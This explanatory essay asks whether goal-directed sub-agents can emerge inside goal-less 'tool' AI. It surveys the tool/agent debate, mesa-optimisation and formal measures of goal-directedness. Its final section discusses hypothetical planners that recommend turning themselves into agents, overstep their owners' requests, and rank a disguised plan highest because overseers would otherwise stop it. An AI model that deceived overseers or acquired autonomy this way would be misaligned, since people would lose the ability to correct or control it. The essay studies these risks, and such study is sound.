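# Can a Goal-Directed Sub-Agent Arise Inside an AI System That Has No Goals of Its Own?

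## The question and where it came from

A route planner such as Google Maps compares possible routes between two places, scores each one on distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The program works the same way whether or not anyone drives the route, and a user who dislikes the result can change a setting and get another. Some people who think about AI safety have hoped that far more capable systems could work in the same way, answering questions about medicine or engineering without having any aims of their own. People disagree about whether such a system could still contain, or create, something that does have aims.

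A sub-agent is a goal-directed process that is part of a larger AI system, called the host system, or that the host system created. Spawning means creating a sub-agent, whether or not anyone intended to. A process is goal-directed if it selects outputs for their probable outcomes and selects different outputs when those outcomes change. An agent is a goal-directed system.

Suppose the drivers in a town ignore every suggested route that uses the ring road. A process aimed at getting them home quickly would stop suggesting the ring road and offer the best route they would take. A plain route planner would keep showing the highest-scoring route, even if it uses the ring road. Formal definitions of goal-directedness disagree about harder cases, but this example is enough to distinguish the two processes.

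### Karnofsky's case for tools

The map example comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a charity that expected advanced AI to pursue goals and worked on making those goals good. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had neglected a distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI. He had been discussing the idea since 2011 with Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's supporters.

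Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given existing data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a human reader, including the action, its likely intermediate outcomes, and other actions that would also score well. The agent instead executes the action. All the intelligence is in the shared first step, so a programmer who can write that step separately can connect it to a display and leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought that almost all existing software allowed this. For example, Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could answer as a contestant or list its candidate answers with a score beside each. He wrote that describing the tool version as wanting something was "a category error", and he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user.

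Some people told Karnofsky that powerful AI would come from programs that rewrite themselves, and that any such program must be an agent. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. Others said a tool would need to go out and gather data. He answered that it could treat its data as fixed and, where more would help, print a recommendation to collect more.

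A deeper objection came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, who had written some years earlier that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because picking one good answer out of all possible answers is already a hard selection problem. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the essay, includes this passage and Karnofsky's reply. He found the passage vague and pointed again to ordinary software, which selects answers well without running as an agent. His reply is fair when a programmer has laid out the search in advance, but it is weaker for a system that must manage a long, open-ended search by itself.

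The case depends on the programmers being able to separate calculating from executing. Karnofsky had an intuition that intelligence in general divides this way, but he was "not highly confident" of it. The division is easy to find in a program that somebody wrote line by line, but the most capable present systems aren't written that way.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts advanced AI into oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out a command and wait for the next, sovereigns that act on long-range aims, and tools. Bostrom defined a tool as a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour". This definition describes what the builders intended, so a system could satisfy it and still behave in a goal-directed way that nobody designed. The definition is also independent of human supervision. *Superintelligence 15*,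 a set of reading-group notes on the book, treats goal-directedness and human oversight as two separate scales, so there could be an "autonomous tool" that runs unattended but pursues no goals.

### Written programs and trained ones

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers choose an objective, which measures how well the network is doing. A learning algorithm, usually gradient descent, then finds parameters that score well on it.

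*The ground of optimization* illustrates the procedure with a single number. To find the square root of two, the program starts from a guess of x = 1.0 and tries to lower the objective (x² − 2)², which reaches its minimum of zero at the root. At the first guess the objective equals 1 and its slope is −4, so a slightly larger x will lower it. The program multiplies the slope by a small step size, say 0.001, and subtracts the result from the guess. The new guess is 1.004, which lowers the objective to about 0.984. Repeating the step brings x to roughly 1.414, where the slope is zero. Nobody gave the program a method for finding square roots. Training a large network follows the same procedure with billions of numbers and an objective (the "loss") that measures error over many examples. The engineers end up with a network that scores well, but without a list of steps they could separate into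 calculating and executing.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. In their example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. They reserve the word optimiser for a system that searches internally among options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser by this definition, and so is the route-finding code in a map program. An optimiser need not be an agent in the sense used here. The route-finding code searches for a short route, but it does not choose what to display according to what the driver will do next. Hubinger and colleagues also stress that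 whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, which an observer cannot simply infer from its behaviour.

Much depends on what the training objective measures. A predictor is a system trained only to estimate what is true or what comes next. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern, gives the example of a network that learns from chemical structures, each labeled by whether it proved to be a useful drug, and then classifies new structures for doctors to test. Gradient descent moves the network's outputs closer to the recorded labels, and what the doctors later do with a prediction does not affect the score.

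In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the system takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and training strengthens whatever tended to bring more reward. Training therefore favours outputs for their consequences. Gwern mentions that YouTube moved from predicting the next video a viewer would watch to choosing recommendations by reinforcement learning. The viewer sees much the same list of videos, but training now favours recommendations for the effects of showing them. Developers of chat models commonly use both methods, first training a network to predict text and then training it with rewards. Strictly speaking, only a network trained only to predict is a predictor.

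### A separate claim: people will want agents

In the essay, Gwern mainly argues that people will build agents on purpose, because agents are worth more. By Amdahl's law, as the other steps in a process get faster, the slowest step increasingly limits the speed of the whole. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, improving the software can at most double their speed, and a rival who removes the supervisor doesn't face that limit. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, people at first chose most of the moves. Gwern says that by around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games. Customers also push developers toward agents, since a person who asks for directions usually wants to be at the destination and doesn't particularly want to drive.

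The other part concerns intelligence. A system that can act can also choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to consult an outside source, so it should learn more from the same effort. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent at least matches the best tool, because an agent can always refrain from acting and merely answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help, and in some settings this condition will be hard to meet.

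If Gwern is right, a policy of building only tools is unstable, because somebody will gain by abandoning it. It does not follow that any tool will produce an agent unasked. Karnofsky had replied to a version of the argument in which teams racing for power choose to build agents. He said the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching dangerous ones. Such measures would do little to stop a tool from spawning an agent unasked. Even if every developer built only tools, someone would still have to find out what was going on inside them.

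A program can also cause harm without having any goal, which is a different problem. Gwern notes that drivers who all follow the same route planner change the traffic it describes, sometimes making a district worse for everyone, even if no part of the program aims to do so.

### Four routes to a sub-agent

People have described four ways in which a host system without goals might spawn a sub-agent.

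A planning system might recommend creating a goal-directed agent. If someone asks for the best way to reach some result, the highest-scoring plan might be to write a program that will pursue the result without further help, or to give the planner itself the power to act. Stuart Armstrong, replying to Karnofsky in *Tools versus agents*, expected the top-ranked action to look more like an instruction to type in a sequence of commands than a grand scheme. Either a person or a scaffold might carry out the plan. A scaffold is ordinary code that runs a model in a loop and supplies it with tools, memory or further copies of the model.

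An agent might also form among the parts that manage a system's own work. A system with a hard problem and limited resources needs a way to choose what to compute next, which results to store and where to search. A component that made these choices based on their expected consequences would be goal-directed, and its actions would be allocations of memory and computing time. Yudkowsky's remark about needing goals in order to think suggests this possibility. Gwern likewise describes planners inside a tool that, while "planning how to plan", arrive at dangerous intermediate aims and carry them out.

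Training might produce a goal-directed sub-agent. Gradient descent searches the possible settings of a network's parameters, and it could reach a setting that makes the network itself search for outputs that score high on some objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser and such a network a mesa-optimiser. They warn against imagining a smaller agent inside the network, since the mesa-optimiser is the network. The host system in this case is therefore the whole training setup, and the sub-agent is the trained network it produces.

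Finally, a predictor might imitate agents. Much of what people write records someone pursuing a goal, such as a tenant disputing a bill or a general planning a retreat. To continue such a text accurately, a predictor has to produce what a person with that goal would have written next. The result is a simulated agent, a character whose goal-directed behaviour the predictor reproduces. Gwern thought the danger of agents arising within tools was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, proved good at imitating agents even though it had learned only to predict text.

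### From "friendly" humans to mesa-optimisers

The worry about training is older than the debate over tools. On 31 December 2003, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, sent a message headed "'friendly' humans?" to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, asking why humans don't faithfully serve their genes' interests. Natural selection had given people desires that used to lead to children, but birth control let them satisfy those desires without having children. Wei Dai feared that a superintelligence would get around its built-in constraints just as easily. In *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI*, which reprints the message, Wei Dai recalls that it went mostly unnoticed and supposes that MIRI reinvented the idea in about 2016.

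Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an article on a website explaining AI alignment and mathematics, probably has the same date. LessWrong's *Optimization daemons* defines daemons as optimisers that result from heavy optimisation pressure on a different system, and gives human beings, produced by natural selection, as the example. Daemons were also called "inner optimizers". Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimization" in 2019, taking *mesa* as the Greek for "below" to match *meta* for "above". They hoped to replace "daemon", which had come out of discussions of humans and evolution and, they thought, carried anthropomorphic connotations. They kept the comparison with evolution, but only as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, a proof that one optimiser can produce another.

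The change of name also narrowed the subject. Arbital's description covered an already capable AI whose internal and external optimisation might "crystallize" into new optimisers, including the parts that manage a running system's searches. Hubinger and colleagues mostly have in mind a simple training algorithm that happens to find a network that is itself an optimiser, although they say some of their reasoning also applies to an intelligent system that chooses to create a subagent.

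## What makes a process goal-directed

In the ring-road example, a route planner is easy to tell from an agent because anyone can picture what each would do if drivers ignored the advice. Bottle caps, thermostats and trained networks are harder to classify. Researchers disagree about them partly because some look for goals in a system's internal workings, some in its past behaviour, and others in how its behaviour would change if its actions began to have different effects.

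### Looking inside for a search

Hubinger and colleagues look at the machinery. Their test, an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective, rules out the bottle cap.

An observer can still invent an objective that fits the bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's "behavioural objective" as the one someone would infer from its behaviour alone. They say that even a bottle cap arguably has one, which gives a score of 1 for doing exactly what the cap does and 0 for anything else. Nobody learns anything from this objective, because the cap gets a perfect score in every situation. A system that searches is more likely to have an informative behavioural objective, because it computes its outputs from an internal objective, and those outputs should keep serving that objective in situations nobody has observed yet.

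It is hard to say what counts as explicit representation. A person planning a career is clearly goal-directed, but nobody can point to where the brain holds the objective, and there may be no such place. The definition also puts the career planner in the same class as gradient descent, which only takes small steps downhill from where it is. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to give a system coherent objectives, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

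### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people may attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do, even if they have not examined its internal workings. He called this the intentional stance.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses examples of systems that can be described either mechanically or as having a goal. Newton's laws explain the parabolic path of a falling stone, but "it wants to reach the ground" does not. Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. "Start heating if the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple, so neither description has an advantage. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can play at a high level even without the program's usual search through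 future moves. A mechanical description of the network would mostly be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is one short sentence. Hubinger and colleagues' definition would exclude the network unless training happened to put a search inside it.

Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compare two families of explanation for a series of moves. The first treats the system as a device, which follows a rule linking what it has just seen and done to its next move. The second treats it as an agent, which takes the best route to some goal, apart from occasional errors. Each family starts with a probability of one half, and the probability then shifts toward the family under which the observed moves are more likely.

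Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured "device" by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured "agent" by about 940 to one. The odds for "agent" rose to nearly 100,000 to one when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon only 36 steps away, because that balloon was hard to reach by following a simple rule. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned toward another looked like a device until the researchers allowed agents to change goals. The result therefore depends on which rules and goals the observer considers, and the researchers describe it as a subjective probability.

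MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a system a score, which they call maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The score measures how much better an observer can predict the system's decisions by assuming that it optimises this function than by guessing at random. A system can have a goal and still be bad at reaching it, so they construct a model for every possible level of success. Each model reaches its level and is otherwise as random as possible, which is what "maximum entropy" means. They then keep the model that predicts best:

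MEG(π, U) = max over m in M(U) of E[ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual way of choosing, U is the utility function and M(U) is the set of models. For each decision, d is the option taken, s is what the system could observe, and n is the number of options. The sum runs over all the decisions in a sequence, and E is the average over the sequences that π produces.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which side it is on. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's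 MEG. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, and a system that cannot affect the outcome scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because neither pattern is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure on a windy grid with a cliff along one edge. The score fell toward zero as they made the player's moves more random. Even a perfect player's score fell when they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the player was aiming for the target.

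A theorem could help detect long-range goals. If a system can influence next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, it must appear at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow as toward next week. An observer therefore doesn't have to wait a week to find evidence.

A system's MEG score depends heavily on which variables the observer measures. Any system that always responds to the same input in the same way gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so calling a language model goal-directed toward the text it writes would mean little. If a system steers something that nobody measured, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as evidence relative to a particular set of variables, and a low score does not show that a system has no goals.

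### A mouse and a habit

Success alone may not show what goal a process has. Suppose a mouse reaches the cheese in a T-shaped maze in all ten trials. It may be seeking cheese or have only learned to turn left. To allow for errors, assume that under each hypothesis the mouse makes the predicted turn with probability 0.95 and the other turn with probability 0.05.

If the cheese was on the left every time, both hypotheses predict ten left turns. Each gives the record a probability of 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1. The ten trials therefore don't help us choose between the hypotheses, and neither would another thousand like them.

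Now suppose the experimenter moved the cheese to the right in five of the ten trials, and the mouse followed it. The five trials with the cheese on the left still favour neither hypothesis. In each of the other five, the observed turn had a probability of 0.95 under "seeks cheese" and 0.05 under "turns left", so each trial multiplies the ratio by 19, and all five multiply it by 19^5, or about 2.5 million. Someone who had thought the habit a thousand times more likely than the goal should now favour the goal by about 2,500 to one.

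MEG depends on the position of the cheese in the same way. A mouse that always turns left scores the full 0.69 for cheese-seeking if the cheese is always on the left, and zero if the cheese is on each side half the time, even though the mouse is the same. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score applies only to the range of situations measured. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from ones that just happened to fit the observed behavior.

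Psychologists use such interventions to study animals. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe experiments in which researchers move the water in a maze to a new location. If a rat soon stops going to the old location, researchers take this as evidence of a goal, because a rat acting from habit would keep going there. Abel and Ho think the hallmark of goals is that they combine with new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch.

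Moving the cheese does not rule out every habit, though, because a mouse that automatically turned toward the smell would also succeed ten times out of ten. To distinguish that reflex from a goal, the experimenter has to change what turning does.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on changes of this kind. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (the rule that links what it observes to what it does) if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

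Kenton and colleagues argue that Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake the rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. They add that the method works poorly for very small choices. A single decision between left and right has such a short description that mentioning a goal cannot make it shorter.

In their own example, a mouse stands on ice. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse's best choice is right. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips more often than not, its best choice becomes left. Over repeated trials, a mouse that seeks cheese would learn to choose left, away from where the cheese usually is. A mouse that only follows the smell of cheese by reflex would keep setting off toward the cheese and would usually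 miss it.

In the full method, the experimenter makes many changes of this kind and records which ones alter the system's decisions. This can also separate ends from means. Suppose the mouse cares about its position only because position determines whether it gets the cheese. If the experimenter breaks that connection, for instance by giving the mouse cheese at random wherever it goes, changes to the ice should no longer affect its choices. If they still do, the mouse cares about position for its own sake.

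Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the old thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, whereas designers who knew about the alteration would have made a different thermostat. They reason similarly about reinforcement learning. Training in a changed environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent, but the finished network, with its parameters frozen, generally is not.

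However, a network with frozen parameters can receive new information through its inputs. If it learned from them that its actions had new effects, and chose differently as a result, it would pass the test without retraining.

### Doubts about measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that follows the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and its behaviour fits all three. Adding a second mouse makes each mouse's best move depend on the other's, and the calculations soon become impractical.

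They don't think looking inside a system solves the problem, because very different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system, as when a mouse that has learned to find cheese is aware only of looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. The networks only sorted data points into groups, so the experiment shows little about systems that plan.

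Rajcic and Søgaard are right that these scores describe how well somebody's model fits a system, which is all Dennett's approach ever offered. The vagueness of goals is a smaller problem for anyone looking for a sub-agent, because they first need to know whether a part of the system steers toward anything at all. If a mouse follows the cheese when it is moved, that is evidence against the explanation that the mouse simply turns left, whether it wants cheddar or any cheese. If that difference matters, the experimenter can replace the cheddar with brie and see whether the mouse still goes to it.

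It is still useful to examine a system's internals where possible. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good aims as systems become more capable, since behaving well may also serve other aims. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions that would show whether a mechanism stores a goal or only appears to.

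### How much is enough

Some accounts describe goal-directedness as a matter of degree. Kenton and colleagues cite six traits listed by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which are self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. A system with all six knows that it is part of the world, considers long sequences of actions, and chooses among them by their outcomes, including distant ones. It also acts as a unit and revises its plans when circumstances change. A chess engine plans and judges its plans by their outcomes, but it lacks self-awareness. Kenton and colleagues say that Ngo means a much stronger kind of agency than their own definition requires.

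In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into three "pillars": affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A scale can only display weights, but a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and favour behaviour that leads to them. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. They call a system agentic to the extent that it has all three, and they think that removing any one would substantially reduce the risk. They work at LawZero, which is trying to build a highly intelligent AI without goals.

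They count a chess engine as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. They say a language model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, although a scaffold or further training can easily make it so. They also say that an ordinary classifier has no preferences, but that one trained to give double weight to a particular class does. This is a looser idea of preference than selecting outputs for their outcomes, because what happens after someone reads the classifier's label doesn't affect which label it chooses.

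### Parts and wholes

In *Decomposing Agency*, a 2024 essay on the online forum LessWrong, owencb divides agency into goals, the ability to act, awareness of the situation and the ability to plan. A person making tea has all four, but they can also be split between different people or systems. A patient wants to get well and can take the pills, while a doctor works out what is wrong and what to prescribe. The executors of a will know the situation, make plans and carry them out, but the goals belong to the person who died.

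A planner can therefore work without a goal of its own. It takes a goal and a description of the situation as inputs and returns an action. People can also plan for goals they don't hold, for example when they work out how a burglar might get into their house. The essay leaves open whether anyone can build a strong, general planner without accidentally including something goal-directed. One of its writers later commented that it contains many more questions than answers.

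A part of a system can have a goal that the whole system lacks. For example, a chess engine running in a web browser searches many moves ahead for positions that lead to a win. The browser also runs email and a weather map, and it displays the game the same way whether the engine wins or loses. Someone who tested only the browser would find no preference about chess and might wrongly conclude that nothing inside it had one.

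A system can also have a goal that none of its parts has. Kenton and colleagues analyse the actor-critic, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic's objective is to predict accurately how much reward each possible action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic's objective doesn't favour high rewards, and the actor responds only to the critic's predictions, but together they choose actions that bring high rewards. A detailed diagram of the system shows two agents, neither of which aims at reward itself, while a simpler diagram shows a single agent that does. Kenton and colleagues consider both diagrams accurate. A diagram that showed only the critic as an agent would be wrong, and would suggest that the system had no incentive to influence the world.

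In a heating system with a thermostat, the sensor only registers the temperature and the heater only gives off heat, but the loop that runs through both of them and the room keeps the temperature steady.

Contracts, targets and the threat of dismissal can keep a company's decisions directed toward profit even if no employee cares about profit for its own sake. The buyer may want a bonus, and the shop assistant may want to go home on time. *Decomposing Agency* describes a publicly traded firm as a legal entity that comes with a goal, shareholder value, and depends on a board of directors to make its plans.

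The main accounts classify these examples as follows.

| | Does it search, using a represented objective? | Does a goal give the simplest description of its behaviour? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | About as simple as a mechanical rule | Only together with its designers |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Only if someone updates its rules |
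| Company | Yes, when its staff compare plans by profit | Yes | Yes, once it learns of the change |

The chess engine gets a mixed result because its model of the game is fixed. If a programmer changed the browser so that every bishop moved like a knight, the engine would still plan as if bishops moved normally.

Kenton and colleagues' conclusions also depend on which variables the investigator includes. Their method can miss a sub-agent if the investigator models only the host system's inputs and outputs. It also treats a human and a robot that share an objective as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error for later work to correct.

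### Five questions for a candidate sub-agent

None of these accounts settles every case, but together they suggest five questions to ask about any part or product of a host system.

1. Does it search? A process that compares options by their expected results can find a strategy that nobody wrote or trained into it. A fixed rule cannot, although a large enough set of rules may be hard to tell from a search, as AlphaGo's network shows.

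2. What does its objective refer to? A chess engine's objective refers to positions in its own memory. Hubinger and colleagues worry particularly about objectives that extend to the real world. The difference can be subtle. A component that aims to reduce the number of slow memory lookups could store its data more cleverly, or it could nudge users toward easier questions.

3. Does it persist? A chess engine's search ends when it has chosen a move. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari that runs from purely reactive behaviour, through goals that are easy to redirect and goals that last for a single context, to goals that survive distractions. Persistence of the goal is different from persistence of the thing that has it. A commenter on *Decomposing Agency* proposed defining an agent as something that maintains its own boundary against disruption, and said that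 this requires an ability to observe and learn. Another replied that bacteria in perfectly uniform surroundings could lose that ability and still survive.

4. Can it affect outputs? MEG is zero for any outcome that a system cannot influence. A part of a host system may have only a narrow channel, such as the moves that a chess engine displays, or it may decide what the rest of the system gets to compute.

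5. Does it adapt when blocked? If someone closes the usual route to an outcome, a goal-directed process should look for another. Getting past the obstacle is not enough. One of the triangles in Orseau and colleagues' grid turned whenever it met a wall, and their calculation still classed it as a device. Stronger evidence would come from placing different obstacles in the way and finding that every detour led to the same destination.

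## Planning systems whose best plan is to build an agent

A planning system can recommend creating an agent even if it is not an agent itself. Suppose a hospital asks a planning system for the cheapest way to halve its waiting list. The system compares thousands of plans, and the one with the best predicted result is to let a copy of the system run the appointments desk, with authority to rebook patients and hire temporary staff. If the managers agree, the hospital acquires a sub-agent, even though the planner only ranked plans.

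Stuart Armstrong made this argument in July 2014, in a short post called *Tools want to become agents*. It has four steps:

1. A tool AI receives a goal and ranks plans by how well they would achieve it with the money, energy and influence its controller has.
2. The tool is itself one of the controller's resources, and an unusually effective one.
3. For almost any goal, the best use of the tool is to run it as an agent with that goal.
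4. The top-ranked plan therefore turns the tool into an agent, or does so as a side effect.

The word "want" in the title is loose, because the tool only has to sort plans by score. The top plan does not have to mention an agent. It could be to copy the tool's software into some other design, or to get people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends. Armstrong told a sceptical commenter that the conclusion certainly holds in a toy example, and that the question is how far it generalises.

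A footnote to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* suggests that Google Maps may already have become a "secret agent" through constant use. If Google repeatedly tests changes on its users and keeps the ones that increase traffic to the service, the service as a whole selects its outputs for their effects on drivers. The agent would have come from the company's testing, not from a plan to build one.

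### What the planner ranks

Some useful systems don't rank plans by their results. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, imagined a tool that takes a person's plan and describes its main consequences. It selects its outputs for their accuracy as descriptions, not for their effect on the world. If the hospital's managers ask such a tool about hiring ten more nurses, it forecasts how the hires would affect the waiting list. Selecting for accuracy doesn't favor mentioning an agent unless somebody asks about one.

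Grace also distinguished between a planner that searches for a plan that would produce a lot of paperclips (the field's stock example of a pointless goal) if somebody carried it out, and one that searches for the words that would lead to the most paperclips if the user read them. A planner that searches for words will favour persuasive ones, and it is already an agent in the sense used here, like the route planner that drops the ring road because drivers ignore it. When a planner searches for plans, being persuasive does not raise a plan's score, because the score assumes that somebody carries the plan out. A plan that sounds too awful to follow can therefore still score highly. Grace accepted that users might still overlook something harmful in such a plan, but the planner would not have designed it to escape their notice.

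A commenter on *Tools want to become agents* argued that a tool would have no reason to be sneaky. If asked for the most efficient way to cure cancer, it might well answer that people should remove its restrictions and tell it to cure cancer, but it would say so openly. Armstrong was less confident of this and replied with two plans, both of which make the tool an agent and give it resources. Plan A is described honestly, while plan B is titled "How to give everyone a hug and a pony". If people start to carry out plan A, somebody will probably notice and stop it, whereas nobody will object to plan B until it is too late. Plan B is therefore more likely to succeed, so the tool ranks it higher, although it never intended to deceive anyone.

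The disagreement is about which assumptions to use, when scoring a plan, about how people will act once it is under way. Suppose that an agent would achieve the goal 95% of the time if nobody interfered, and that a plan with no agent would achieve it 60% of the time. Suppose also that people would stop an openly described agent 70% of the time and a disguised one 10% of the time.

| Plan | Score if everyone cooperates | Score if the planner predicts interference |
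|---|---|---|
| Openly create an agent | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Create an agent under a disguise | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary plan | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the scoring assumes that people will cooperate, the plan to build an agent scores highest, and disguising it adds nothing. If the planner predicts that people will interfere, the honest version scores lower than the ordinary plan, and the disguised version scores higher than both. In this example, better forecasting leads to worse advice. Designers could make the planner assume that everyone cooperates, but it would then recommend many plans that fail because people object to them.

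### The planner as one of the resources

Armstrong's argument works only if the tool's options include itself or other software like it. A route planner chooses only among roads, so its plans can't include a route planner.

Some commenters thought this would require the tool to have a model of its own workings and of what would happen if somebody changed them. One of them imagined a machine with two modules, each useful for a different type of problem. Its owner has only a type A problem today and asks for the cheapest solution, so the machine sells module B on eBay and counts the proceeds against the cost. The owner may need module B tomorrow, but the request didn't cover future needs. The second step requires only that the machine treat its own parts as assets, which it does here without any concern for its survival.

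A planner could recommend an AI agent, as it would recommend a plumber, if its model of the world includes the facts that such agents exist and that people can buy or write them. The model doesn't have to include the fact that the planner runs on similar software. This makes the second step easy for a planner with a broad model of the world, and hard for one whose model covers only roads.

### When an agent gets the best score

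Armstrong thought that the plan to create an agent would become more attractive as the AI became smarter. Experiments on people working with AI give this some support. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis, covers 171 effects from studies that also tested the AI alone. On average, the human and AI together did better than the human alone, but about 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

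An earlier meta-analysis, which reached a version of this finding, included an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people alone were right 55% of the time, people with AI help 69%, and the AI alone 73%. A planner that ranked the three arrangements by accuracy would recommend leaving the people out. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports from the same meta-analysis that when people were better than the AI at a task, the two together usually did better than either alone. Combining them also tended to improve results on tasks that involved creating content and worsen them on tasks that involved making decisions.

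These experiments measure the cost of keeping a person in the process, but not the benefit of giving the AI a goal, since a program can label hotel reviews without supervision and without having a goal. A planner could often avoid the cost of human checking by recommending a simple automatic process. An agent has an advantage when the work is long and too unpredictable for anyone to write down the right responses beforehand. That might be true of managing the hospital's waiting list, but it isn't true of labelling reviews.

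Another commenter on *Tools want to become agents* thought an AI would prefer to build more tools, because agents are harder to predict, even for other AIs. Armstrong answered that the AI could design an agent obedient to a particular goal. This reply assumes the planner knows how to make an obedient agent. If it doesn't, and its forecasts are realistic, it should rate the plan lower because the agent might disobey.

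The most practical objection was that people ask Google Maps for directions every day and get directions. Armstrong had said that anyone who could write such a limited goal had solved the problem of "reduced impact", which means getting an AI to achieve something while changing little else, and most of the wider safety problem too. Someone else pointed out that Google's engineers had narrowed the options by hand to ordinary cars on ordinary roads, and that navigation software had still sent drivers off cliffs and across airport runways. The objector replied that an AI that understood language as well as a human would narrow a request much as a person would.

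A good understanding of language would help the planner with requests whose limits everyone takes for granted. It helps less when the user wants the planner to consider unusual options, which is often why people ask for a plan. The hospital's managers might welcome an automated appointments desk, but they did not say in their request how much independence it should have.

### "And stop"

A tool does nothing by default, so one commenter expected that a tool told to do a finite task "and stop" would not create an agent to continue the task. Armstrong replied that a tool told to stop after offering a plan could still offer a plan that would turn the tool into an agent. The instruction ends the tool's computation, but the plan takes effect afterwards.

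The commenter had in mind a different instruction, in which stopping is part of the goal. If someone tells a tool to make a million paperclips and stop, an agent with a permanent goal of making paperclips would break the instruction, so plans that leave an agent running should get a low score. Armstrong's reply is correct for a planner that merely halts after printing its answer, and the commenter's is correct for a planner that scores plans partly on whether everything comes to an end. Instructions for the second kind of planner are much harder to write, because somebody has to define "everything".

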